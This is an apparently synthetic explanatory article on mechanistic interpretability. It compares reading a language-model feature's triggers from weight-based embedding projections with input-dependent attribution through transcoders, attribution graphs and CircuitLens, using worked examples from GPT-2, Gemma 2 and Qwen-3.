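# Reading a language-model feature from its weights or from its inputs: when embedding projections name the tokens that trigger it, and when they mislead

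## How a feature reads from and writes to the model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained model, the steps that lead from its input to its prediction. Much of this work studies features, which are directions in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Researchers take each feature to stand for one concept or pattern, such as Arabic script or legal vocabulary. Automatic methods now find millions of features but don't label them, so researchers have to work out what each one means.

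A researcher can find out what makes a feature respond in two ways. One is to inspect the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, which are the same for every text and can be read without running the model. The other is to run the model on particular texts and trace what made the feature respond. Reading the weights takes little compute, but it sometimes suggests words to which the feature never responds. Following a word through the model shows how this can happen.

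### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model's embedding matrix, $W_E$, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, each a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model first looks up each token's row of $W_E$ and uses it as the starting vector at that token's position in the text.

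After that, every layer adds something. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, a layer updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it. So at any depth, the residual stream equals the token's embedding plus the output of every attention head and MLP layer so far. Most methods for reading features rely on the fact that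 the dot product of a fixed vector with this sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term.

Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head scores every position up to and including the current one by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each of those positions. It uses the scores to form a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies the sum by its output-value matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. After even one attention layer, the vector at "bank" may contain information about a "river" five words earlier.

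An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons has an input vector and an output vector. The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the stream, passes the result through a non-linear function $g$, and adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by that number:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Modern transformers also normalize the stream before each of these blocks and once more before the prediction. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and some other models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean. The division complicates analyses that treat the stream as a sum, because the divisor depends on the whole vector and therefore on the text. Researchers usually treat the divisor as a constant,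 which makes normalization linear up to a shift and lets them fold it into the neighbouring weights. They can find the constant for a given text by running the model, but a reading from weights alone has to approximate it or leave it out.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score per possible next token, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each of these.

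$W_E$ encodes which token is present and $W_U$ scores which token comes next, so $W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, despite the name "unembedding". Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a zero-layer transformer, which can only multiply the token's embedding by the unembedding. At best, it reproduces the statistics of which token follows which, so "Obama" scores highly after "Barack". Some models, including Google's Gemma 2 models, nonetheless use a single matrix for both jobs, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B keeps two separate matrices, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses Gemma 2 and Llama to compare the two designs. When embeddings are tied, a vector in the stream that points towards a token's embedding also raises that token's score as the next token, ignoring normalization.

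### Neurons and superposition

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues had earlier found that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

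The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. If each feature gets one of these almost perpendicular directions, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, and this noise is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, and a non-linear step at the output filtered out small amounts of noise. Rarely active features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with one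 another, and the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference.

The same trade makes sense for large models. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, by the middle of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. This crowding also creates interference weights, which are connections between features that the model does not use.

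Superposition does not account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminates superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose four equally likely features each predict a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the neuron that fires for two features. Making the model sparser will therefore not produce readable neurons, so researchers have looked for readable directions instead.

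### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Finding them is a problem of dictionary learning: given a large collection of activation vectors, find a long list of directions such that each vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from $z$:

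$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a single layer of 512 neurons.

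For a single feature, the encoding step is $z_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $e_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The bias $b_i$ is normally negative, and the feature fires only if the dot product $e_i \cdot x$ exceeds $-b_i$. With a bias of $-5$, a dot product of 7 gives an activation of 2, while dot products of 4 and $-30$ both give 0. Some SAEs replace ReLU with a function that has an explicit cut-off, and there too a positive dot product is not enough to make the feature fire.

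Transcoders have the same architecture as SAEs but a different training target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a transcoder to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so the first term of the loss becomes $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. The transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE represents the activations at one point in the model. Transcoders were built to trace that computation from feature to feature without untangling thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linearity.

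### One vector reads, the other writes

In both kinds of dictionary, each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector, $e_i$, determines how strongly the feature fires on a given stream. The decoder vector, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature contributes when it fires, scaled by its activation. (An SAE doesn't change the model. Its decoder vector gives the feature's share of the activations, which an experimenter can subtract to see what changes.) Either vector can be compared directly with $W_E$ or $W_U$ only if it lies in the residual stream's space. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues works on neuron activations, so they had to multiply each decoder vector by the MLP's output weights before comparing it with any token.

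*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used one vector both to detect a feature and to define it. The team expected the two directions to be nearly the same, and sharing the weights halved memory use. Bricken and colleagues let the two vectors differ and found that they diverged in training. Three of their features respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). These features have similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors tilt away from one another, which keeps one feature from firing on another's input. When Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. His explanation is that the encoder has to distinguish the feature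 from its neighbours, whereas the decoder has to represent the feature regardless of them. In the Gemma 2 SAEs that Liu and Deng examined, however, the two vectors align closely.

A feature can be described by the inputs that make it fire or by its effect on the output when it fires. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the score of "s" as the next token, as in "let's". A researcher who saw only this effect might easily think the feature detects the letter s. Other features make sense from only one side. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they found no simple account of the inputs that activate it.

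### Describing a feature by its strongest examples

The usual way to find out what makes a feature fire is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly (its max-activating examples), and look for what they have in common. Dunefsky and colleagues did this by hand for 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Only 6 of those transcoder features and 16 of those SAE features seemed to be token-based, meaning that they fire on a single token regardless of the surrounding text. The others are context-dependent, and a list of tokens describes them only partially at best.

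Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so a second language model now writes most of the descriptions. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, the model under study processes 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, an explainer model receives 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. A scorer model then uses the description to predict which further passages activate the feature. They put the cost of the explanations at \$200 per million features, but checking them can cost far more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about \$50 on 540 features, \$5 for explanations and \$45 for scoring. At that rate, a million features would cost over \$90,000.

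The method depends heavily on the input text. In one Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired on their 10 million tokens. On a sample closer to the original training data, only 1% never fired. Features that never fire get no description. Descriptions based on the strongest examples tend to be precise but fail for weaker activations, while those based on a sample across the whole range can be too broad to be informative. Strong and weak activations can occur on very different tokens. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues fires strongly, but 25% of those on which it barely fires.

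A marked token also shows where a feature fired, but the cause may lie several words earlier. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, complain that explainer models shown only activations often fall back on phrases such as "variety of words on variety of topics". Bricken and colleagues tried to keep the explainer from confusing the effect of context with that of the token. Of the 49 examples they gave it, ten showed the tokens that most strongly activated the feature in other contexts. Yet when they applied their automated scoring to a transformer with random weights, the median score was higher than for the trained model. Many of the random model's features fired on only one token, which makes them trivial to describe. A good score therefore shows that a description fits the data, which can happen even when the model has learned nothing. Liu and Deng object that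 this whole approach is correlational, since it lists the contexts in which a feature appears but doesn't show what the feature does there.

Two other methods use the model's own computations. The first uses only weights. It takes the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every row of $W_E$, which scores each token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger (the embedding projection). It also multiplies the decoder vector by $W_U$ to show which next tokens the feature promotes (the unembedding projection). This method needs no text or explainer model, and its results are input-invariant, meaning they are the same whatever the model is reading. The second method, input-dependent attribution, starts from one text on which the feature fired and divides the dot product behind that activation among the earlier features, attention heads and tokens that contributed to it, so its results are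 specific to that text.

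## How attribution explains one activation on one text

The residual stream is a sum, so the dot product behind a single activation splits into contributions from individual components. The model's non-linear parts cause most of the difficulty.

### The sum behind an activation

Take feature $j$ in a transcoder that reads the stream just before some MLP layer. At position $t$, the feature fires if the following number is above zero:

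$$h_j = e_j \cdot x_t + b_j$$

As before, $e_j$ is the encoder vector and $b_j$ the bias, and $x_t$ is the stream at that point. Dunefsky and colleagues replace each earlier MLP output in the stream with the output of that layer's transcoder, which is a sum of decoder vectors $d_i$, each scaled by its feature's activation $z_i$. Whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce goes into an error term $\varepsilon$. Leaving normalization aside, this gives

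$$h_j = e_j\cdot \text{emb}_t \;+\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j) \;+\; \sum_h e_j\cdot \text{attn}_h \;+\; e_j\cdot\varepsilon \;+\; \text{biases}$$

The index $i$ runs over the earlier transcoder features at position $t$, and $h$ runs over the earlier attention heads.

Suppose that the token's embedding contributes 1, an earlier feature 4, an attention head 2.5 and the error term $-0.5$. The total is 7, and with a bias of $-5$ the feature's activation is 2. Attribution divides the 7 among the components, because only the part before the threshold is a sum. The head supplied about a third of the 7, but without it the total would be 4.5, which is too small to overcome the bias, and the feature would not fire. A component's share therefore measures how much it added, and removing the component can lower the activation by more or less than that.

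The central result of Dunefsky and colleagues is the term for an earlier feature, $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. The activation $z_i$ depends on the input, so finding it requires running the model. The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$, called the virtual weight between the two features, is the same for every input. If the virtual weight is 2, the earlier feature adds 4 wherever its activation is 2, and nothing wherever it is inactive.

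They motivate the split with a hypothetical feature that depends on an earlier feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text can show that the Polish feature mattered there, but not whether a feature for English surnames would have had the same effect. We can read that from the virtual weights for all earlier features at once, with no further text. Whether the later feature fires still depends on the rest of the sum, which varies with the text.

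### Why SAE features do not allow the same split

SAEs don't give this result across an MLP layer. Take one SAE feature in the stream before the layer and another on the layer's output. The layer's own neurons lie between them. A common way to compute the earlier feature's contribution is to multiply its activation by the gradient of the later feature's input, meaning how much that input changes for a small change in the activation. In the notation for MLP neurons, where neuron $u$ has input vector $w^{\text{in}}_u$, output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$ and non-linear function $g$, the result is

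$$z_i\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial z_i} \;=\; z_i \sum_u g'(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\,(d_i\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\,(w^{\text{out}}_u\cdot e_j)$$

The last two factors are fixed, but the slope $g'$ depends on the whole stream $x$, and so on the text. A ReLU neuron's slope is 1 if it is active and 0 if not. Suppose the earlier feature feeds two such neurons, A and B, and each unit of its activation passes on $+3$ through A and $-2$ through B. The connection then has strength 3 on a text where only A is active, 1 where both are active, and $-2$ where only B is active. Even the sign depends on the text, so no single number computed from the weights describes the connection. Averaging over many texts gives one number, but Dunefsky and colleagues object that the average no longer explains any particular text.

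A transcoder also has a non-linearity, but it is inside the earlier feature's activation $z_i$. Only fixed vectors and a sum lie between that activation and the later feature's threshold. Researchers can still use gradients to trace SAE features on a single text, but this gives them no separate part, independent of the text, that describes what the MLP does in general.

### Credit that arrives through attention heads

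When a feature fires because of an earlier word, the credit arrives through attention heads. At position $t$, a head's output is $\sum_s \alpha_{ts} W_{OV}\,x_s$, where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to position $s$ and $W_{OV}$ is the head's output-value matrix. Taking the dot product with $e_j$ and regrouping gives the contribution of position $s$ through this head:

$$\alpha_{ts}\,\bigl(W_{OV}^{\top} e_j\bigr)\cdot x_s$$

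The vector $W_{OV}^{\top} e_j$ works like an encoder vector at the earlier position $s$. Its dot product with the stream there measures how much the stream would contribute to feature $j$ through the head, before scaling by attention. The stream at $s$ is also a sum, so this contribution can be divided in the same way. If feature $i$ fired at $s$, it contributes $\alpha_{ts}\, z_i\,(d_i \cdot W_{OV}^{\top} e_j)$ through the head. Of these factors, only the attention $\alpha_{ts}$ and the activation $z_i$ depend on the text.

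After finding that feature $i$ mattered, the method repeats the attribution with that feature's encoder vector, scaled by the virtual weight, to find what contributed to feature $i$. Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the largest contributions at each step and merge the resulting paths into a graph, counting each shared segment once.

Researchers tested the method by trying to work out what a feature does without seeing any text on which it fires. They took feature 355 in the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, and picked a text in which it fired at strength 11.91 on the 37th token. They could see the positions and the attributions but not the words. At position 37, strong contributions came from layer-0 features whose embedding projections consisted of semicolons. Attention heads carried contributions from a feature for years at position 36, one for surnames at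 position 35 and one for an opening bracket at position 31. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The text turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and other strong examples were citations of the same kind.

The case study also depended on weights, because attribution by itself yields a list of numbered features and positions, and the labels on the layer-0 features came from embedding projections. It is one of a handful of case studies, and Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic evaluation would strengthen the results.

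Attention matters just as much in completing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, a task that earlier researchers had studied at the level of neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and looked at the layer-10 features whose activations varied most from prompt to prompt. The strongest contributions to these features through one head in layer 9 came from layer-0 features for two-digit numbers. So the head was carrying the starting year forward, and the layer-10 features responded by raising the scores of later years.

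### From frozen non-linearities to an attribution graph

Following paths head by head becomes unwieldy in larger models, because information may pass through several heads in a row. A team at the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, collapses all of these routes into one matrix. They run the model on a text and then hold three things at the values they took on that text: the attention patterns, the divisors in the normalization steps and the outputs of the MLP layers. What remains is linear. The matrix of derivatives of the stream at the later feature's position with respect to the stream at the earlier feature's position, called a Jacobian and written $J$, then gives the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$:

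$$A_{i\to j} = z_i\,\bigl(e_j^{\top} J\, d_i\bigr)$$

Ignoring normalization, if only the residual stream connects the two features, $J$ is the identity matrix and the expression reduces to the earlier formula. If attention heads connect them too, $J$ also contains each head's output-value matrix, weighted by its frozen attention, and the products of these weighted matrices for chains of heads. The derivative treats MLP outputs as fixed because the graph already represents the MLP layers with transcoder features, and letting the derivative flow through them would count the same influence twice.

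Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe how to turn this formula into an attribution graph, which they did for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models:

1. Run the model on the text and replace each MLP layer with its transcoder plus an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. On this text, and only on this text, the result behaves exactly like the original model. Ameisen and colleagues call it the local replacement model.
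2. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization divisors.
3. Choose a target, such as a feature that fired. Place its encoder vector at the point where the feature reads the stream and run one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. At every earlier node, take the dot product of the gradient with what that node wrote to the stream. A single backward pass yields every edge into the target.
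4. Start from the likeliest next tokens, then repeat step 3 for the most influential features, up to a limit of 7,500.

The finished graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, transcoder features, error terms and next-token scores. Each edge is one of the contributions above, and the edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. Hanna and Ameisen report that building the graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Anthropic announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for tracing openly available models, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025). The library also lets researchers set a feature to any value and see how the output changes.

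Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. How far to prune is a judgement call. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

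A graph separates a feature's direct effects from those that pass through other features. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contains "accountant" features, which feed features that promote "a" or "an". To test whether the "accountant" features act directly on the output, Hanna and Ameisen changed the strength of those features while holding all others fixed. This affected the article much less than when the other features could respond. Much of the influence therefore passes through the intermediate features, and a list of direct contributions to the output would omit it.

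Such intermediate steps are needed partly because a feature's input is a sum. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that reads the two numbers in an addition problem directly and should fire whenever they sum to 5, as in 1+4 and 2+3. Its input before the threshold is the sum of one term for each number, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature fires on both correct problems, it must therefore fire on at least one of the wrong ones. A feature for "the sum is 5" needs other features to do part of the computation first. In the graphs for two-digit addition, such features appear between the ones for the separate numbers and the ones for the sum.

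### What an edge from a token includes

An attribution graph also has edges that run straight from a token to a feature, and these are easy to confuse with the embedding projection. For the token at position $s$, the edge is $e_j^{\top} J\,\text{emb}_s$ and the projection is $e_j \cdot \text{emb}_s$. The projection contains only the path along the residual stream at a single position, while the edge also contains every path through frozen attention.

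This matters even for the token on which the feature fires, because a head can attend to its own position. With one attention layer before the feature, and leaving out normalization, the edge from that token is

$$e_j\cdot\text{emb}_t \;+\; \sum_h \alpha^{h}_{tt}\; e_j\cdot \bigl(W^{h}_{OV}\,\text{emb}_t\bigr)$$

Suppose the projection gives a token a score of only 0.5. If one head attends to that token's own position with weight 0.9, and its matrix turns the embedding into a vector whose dot product with $e_j$ is 10, the edge is $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$. The token would rank as a major cause of the activation in a graph, but a projection might place it far below tokens that have nothing to do with the feature. Something similar happens with L20F8684, a feature for "all" in Gemma 2 2B. Its graph includes a strong edge from "all", but its projection consists of unrelated tokens.

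The gap is wider for earlier tokens, because their embeddings can reach the feature only through attention. The bare projection has no counterpart to an edge that runs through attention. We can project through a chosen head by taking the dot product of $W_{OV}^{\top} e_j$ with every embedding. The result shows what the head would pass on to the feature if it attended to each token, but how much it attends to each one depends on the text.

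### CircuitLens: from single texts to a description

An attribution graph explains one activation, but a feature description has to cover many. CircuitLens, by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, runs attribution on a sample of texts for each feature and groups the texts by what caused the feature to fire. No one has to inspect the graphs by hand, although a language model still writes the final description.

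The researchers run the model on 24 million tokens and sort a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength. They then draw 100 texts, giving more weight to texts from bins with few activations, so that the sample includes rare, strong activations as well as weaker ones.

Next, they choose which tokens to mask in each text. For every attention head and every earlier token, they compute the contribution given by the formula for heads, $\alpha_{ts}\,(W_{OV}^{\top} e_j)\cdot x_s$, and keep only the pairs of head and token that stand out. They mask every token except those in the kept pairs and those on which the feature fired. This is useful when the activating word reveals little. Feature L21F612, for example, responds to several kinds of text, and in passages about anatomy it often fires on words such as "and", "our" and "the". An explainer model that sees the full text with only those words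 highlighted has to guess the topic from the surrounding text.

CircuitLens can also trace a feature forward to the words it helps produce. The model continues each text for up to 15 tokens, and CircuitLens computes which of those tokens the feature promoted. Feature L21F91, for example, fires on "on" and on certain verbs, but those tokens do little to explain it. Its main effect is to help the model write phrases such as "the basis of".

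The method then clusters the texts by shared contributors. For each text, it lists the earlier transcoder features and attention heads that contributed most to the feature's activation, and records how many positions back each head's contributing token was. It discards contributors that appear in only a small share of the texts as noise. The similarity of two texts is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one text has contributors A, B and C and another has B, C and D, the similarity is $2/4 = 0.5$. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups similar texts without a preset number of clusters and leaves outliers ungrouped. An explainer model reads the masked texts in each cluster, writes a description of each cluster, and combines these descriptions into one for the feature.

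Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (L12F619) illustrates what attribution adds. The words it fires on form clusters of related words, but they suggest no general rule. Golimblevskaia and colleagues kept only the tokens that contributed through attention, and found that each entity the feature fires on is either mentioned explicitly among those tokens or accompanied by a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The feature seems to respond to references to something the reader is meant to recognize already. No list of triggering tokens could capture this, since almost any noun can play that role. An embedding projection also can't register a "this" just before the noun, because it scores each token in isolation.

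In this example, the clustering splits what looks like one pattern into several groups, and the researchers suggest that better settings would produce more general clusters. The average number of clusters per feature also varies widely by layer. It is 1.05 in layer 0, because features there mostly respond to single tokens, 4.5 in layer 7, and 2.8 in layer 12. Some of these clusters reflect real differences in meaning, and others may be variants of the same mechanism.

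Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the descriptions with FADE, a framework in which a language model judges how well a description matches a feature's behaviour. CircuitLens descriptions based on 24 million tokens were competitive with, and sometimes better than, those that a purely activation-based method produced from 2.3 billion. Far fewer features had descriptions too vague to generate activating examples. The best results came from CircuitLens with the larger dataset, so the method needs less data but still benefits from more. Several members of the team also helped build FADE, so an outside evaluation would make these scores more convincing.

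### What attribution leaves out

Each attribution covers only the text it was computed on. CircuitLens analyzes 100 texts per feature, which takes about 8 hours for 1,000 features on a single high-end GPU, or 20 hours if it also follows 15 generated tokens. Without the generated tokens, one layer with 16,000 features would take about 130 hours. Another option is to average attributions over a large dataset, but the averages depend on which texts the dataset contains.

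Attribution also describes the transcoders, which only approximate the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. They built one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model. Without the error terms, the resulting model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded easy cases by choosing prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Adding the error terms restores the original output on a given text, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the tokens of the prompt, and the rest to error nodes. With ordinary transcoders of the same total size, only 37% traced back to tokens.

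A graph can also match the model's output while describing the wrong mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated further features for Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model does strengthen the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer.

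For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues test a graph's predictions by changing features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence of the earlier feature on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier one off. They also made the same disturbances in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore useful for suggesting which features matter, but its individual numbers are less reliable.

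The largest omission is why a head attends to a particular position. Graphs built with frozen attention patterns show only what the head carried from one position to another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have clear paths to the output, while "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which their method cannot show. Their interventions would not reveal it either, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed. The masking step in CircuitLens has the same gap. If a token only steers a head towards another token, the formula for heads gives it no attribution, and the mask may remove it.

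Part of the algebra for closing this gap already exists. Ameisen and colleagues point to the approach of Elhage and colleagues, who analysed the query and key computation of a head separately from what the head carries. Before the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, a head's score for attending from position $t$ to position $s$ is proportional to $x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_s$, where the matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Both streams are sums, so the score splits into terms of the form

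$$z_i\, z_k\,\bigl(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_k\bigr)$$

with feature $i$ at position $t$ and feature $k$ at position $s$. Credit goes to pairs of features: one at the current position and one at the position it attends to. A full explanation of an activation would need these pairs for every head that contributed. The softmax adds a further complication, which Dunefsky and colleagues propose to handle by approximation. It weighs each score against the scores of all other positions, so a token can receive most of a head's attention simply because the other tokens scored lower.

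## What the embedding projection computes

The sum behind an activation has one term that involves no earlier feature and no attention head. This term is $e_j\cdot\text{emb}_t$, the direct contribution of the token at the feature's own position, and it splits into two factors just as the feature terms do. Think of each token $v$ in the vocabulary as a feature whose decoder vector is the token's row of the embedding matrix, $W_E[v]$, and whose activation is 1 where the token appears and 0 everywhere else. The token's contribution is then

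$$[\text{1 if the token at } t \text{ is } v,\ \text{else } 0]\;\times\;\bigl(W_E[v]\cdot e_j\bigr)$$

Only the first factor depends on the text. To get the second factor for the whole vocabulary at once, researchers multiply the embedding matrix by the feature's encoder vector:

$$p_j = W_E\,e_j$$

The embedding projection, which Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding, gives one score per token. Researchers sort the scores and read the tokens at the top. In GPT-2 small, which has a vocabulary of just over 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the calculation takes about 40 million multiplications, which a laptop does in a moment.

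Ignoring normalization, a score of 6 for "harbour" means that the token adds 6 to the feature's input through the residual stream, regardless of its position or context. The score leaves out every other influence on the feature.

### The terms left out

Let $r(v,c)$ stand for the rest of the sum when token $v$ appears in context $c$. The feature fires when

$$p_j[v] + r(v,c) > -b_j$$

The projection gives only the first term. Its ranking of tokens matches the feature's behaviour if $r$ varies much less across tokens than $p_j$ does. If $r$ varies more, the ranking can be wrong.

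The simplest term the projection omits is the bias $b_j$. It is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it does set how high a token must score to trigger the feature. Two features with the same encoder vector but biases of $-5$ and $-1$ have identical projections, but if nothing else contributes to the sum, a token that scores 4 triggers only the second.

GPT-2 also adds a position embedding to each token embedding before the first layer, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes. At any one position, this vector contributes the same amount whichever token is there, so it acts like a small extra bias that varies with position.

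Attention heads add a transformed version of the current token when they attend to its own position, and they add information from earlier tokens. A score for a single token can't include that information from earlier tokens.

Earlier MLP layers can reorder the tokens even when the context plays no part, because their output depends on the token itself. Suppose a feature has a bias of $-5$, and its projection is 6 for "owl" and 3 for "harbour". If the earlier MLP layers add nothing, the feature fires on "owl" but not on "harbour". But if one of them contributes $-2$ for "owl" and $+4$ for "harbour", the totals before the bias are 4 and 7, so the feature fires only on "harbour", although "owl" still ranks first in the projection.

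At a given position in a text, normalization scales every term equally, but the divisor differs from token to token. A token with an unusually long embedding can therefore score highly in the raw projection and lose much of that advantage after normalization.

How much these omissions matter depends partly on the layer. The input to a transcoder for the first MLP layer contains only the token embedding, the position embedding and the output of one attention layer, so no earlier MLP can change how the tokens rank. Dunefsky and colleagues also observe that features in this layer tend to respond to single tokens, and a list of tokens can describe such features.

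Their example is a feature in the first-layer transcoder of GPT-2 small. The five tokens with the highest projection scores are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". GPT-2 breaks uncommon names into pieces, and these are all surname endings. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the feature fires on European surnames, mainly Polish ones, although "chenko" is typical of Ukrainian names and "oglu" of Turkish ones. An arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to rank five surname endings highest among 50,000 tokens, so the list is good evidence of what the encoder vector points towards, but weaker evidence about any single token. We can't tell from the scores alone whether "oglu" clears the threshold in real text, or whether the feature also fires on hundreds of lower-scoring names.

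### Reaching later layers through the first

The direct path may matter little for features in later layers, at least in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in that model, measured the model's average prediction error on 3,000 web documents, then measured it again with each token's embedding subtracted from the stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. The error fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so on average later layers do no worse without the original embedding. Individual features may still read the embedding directly, but the result suggests that most of the information later layers use about a token reaches them through the first MLP layer. Earlier studies of particular circuits in GPT-2 small had also found that where a circuit depended on a token's identity, the output of the first MLP layer was often more important than the embedding.

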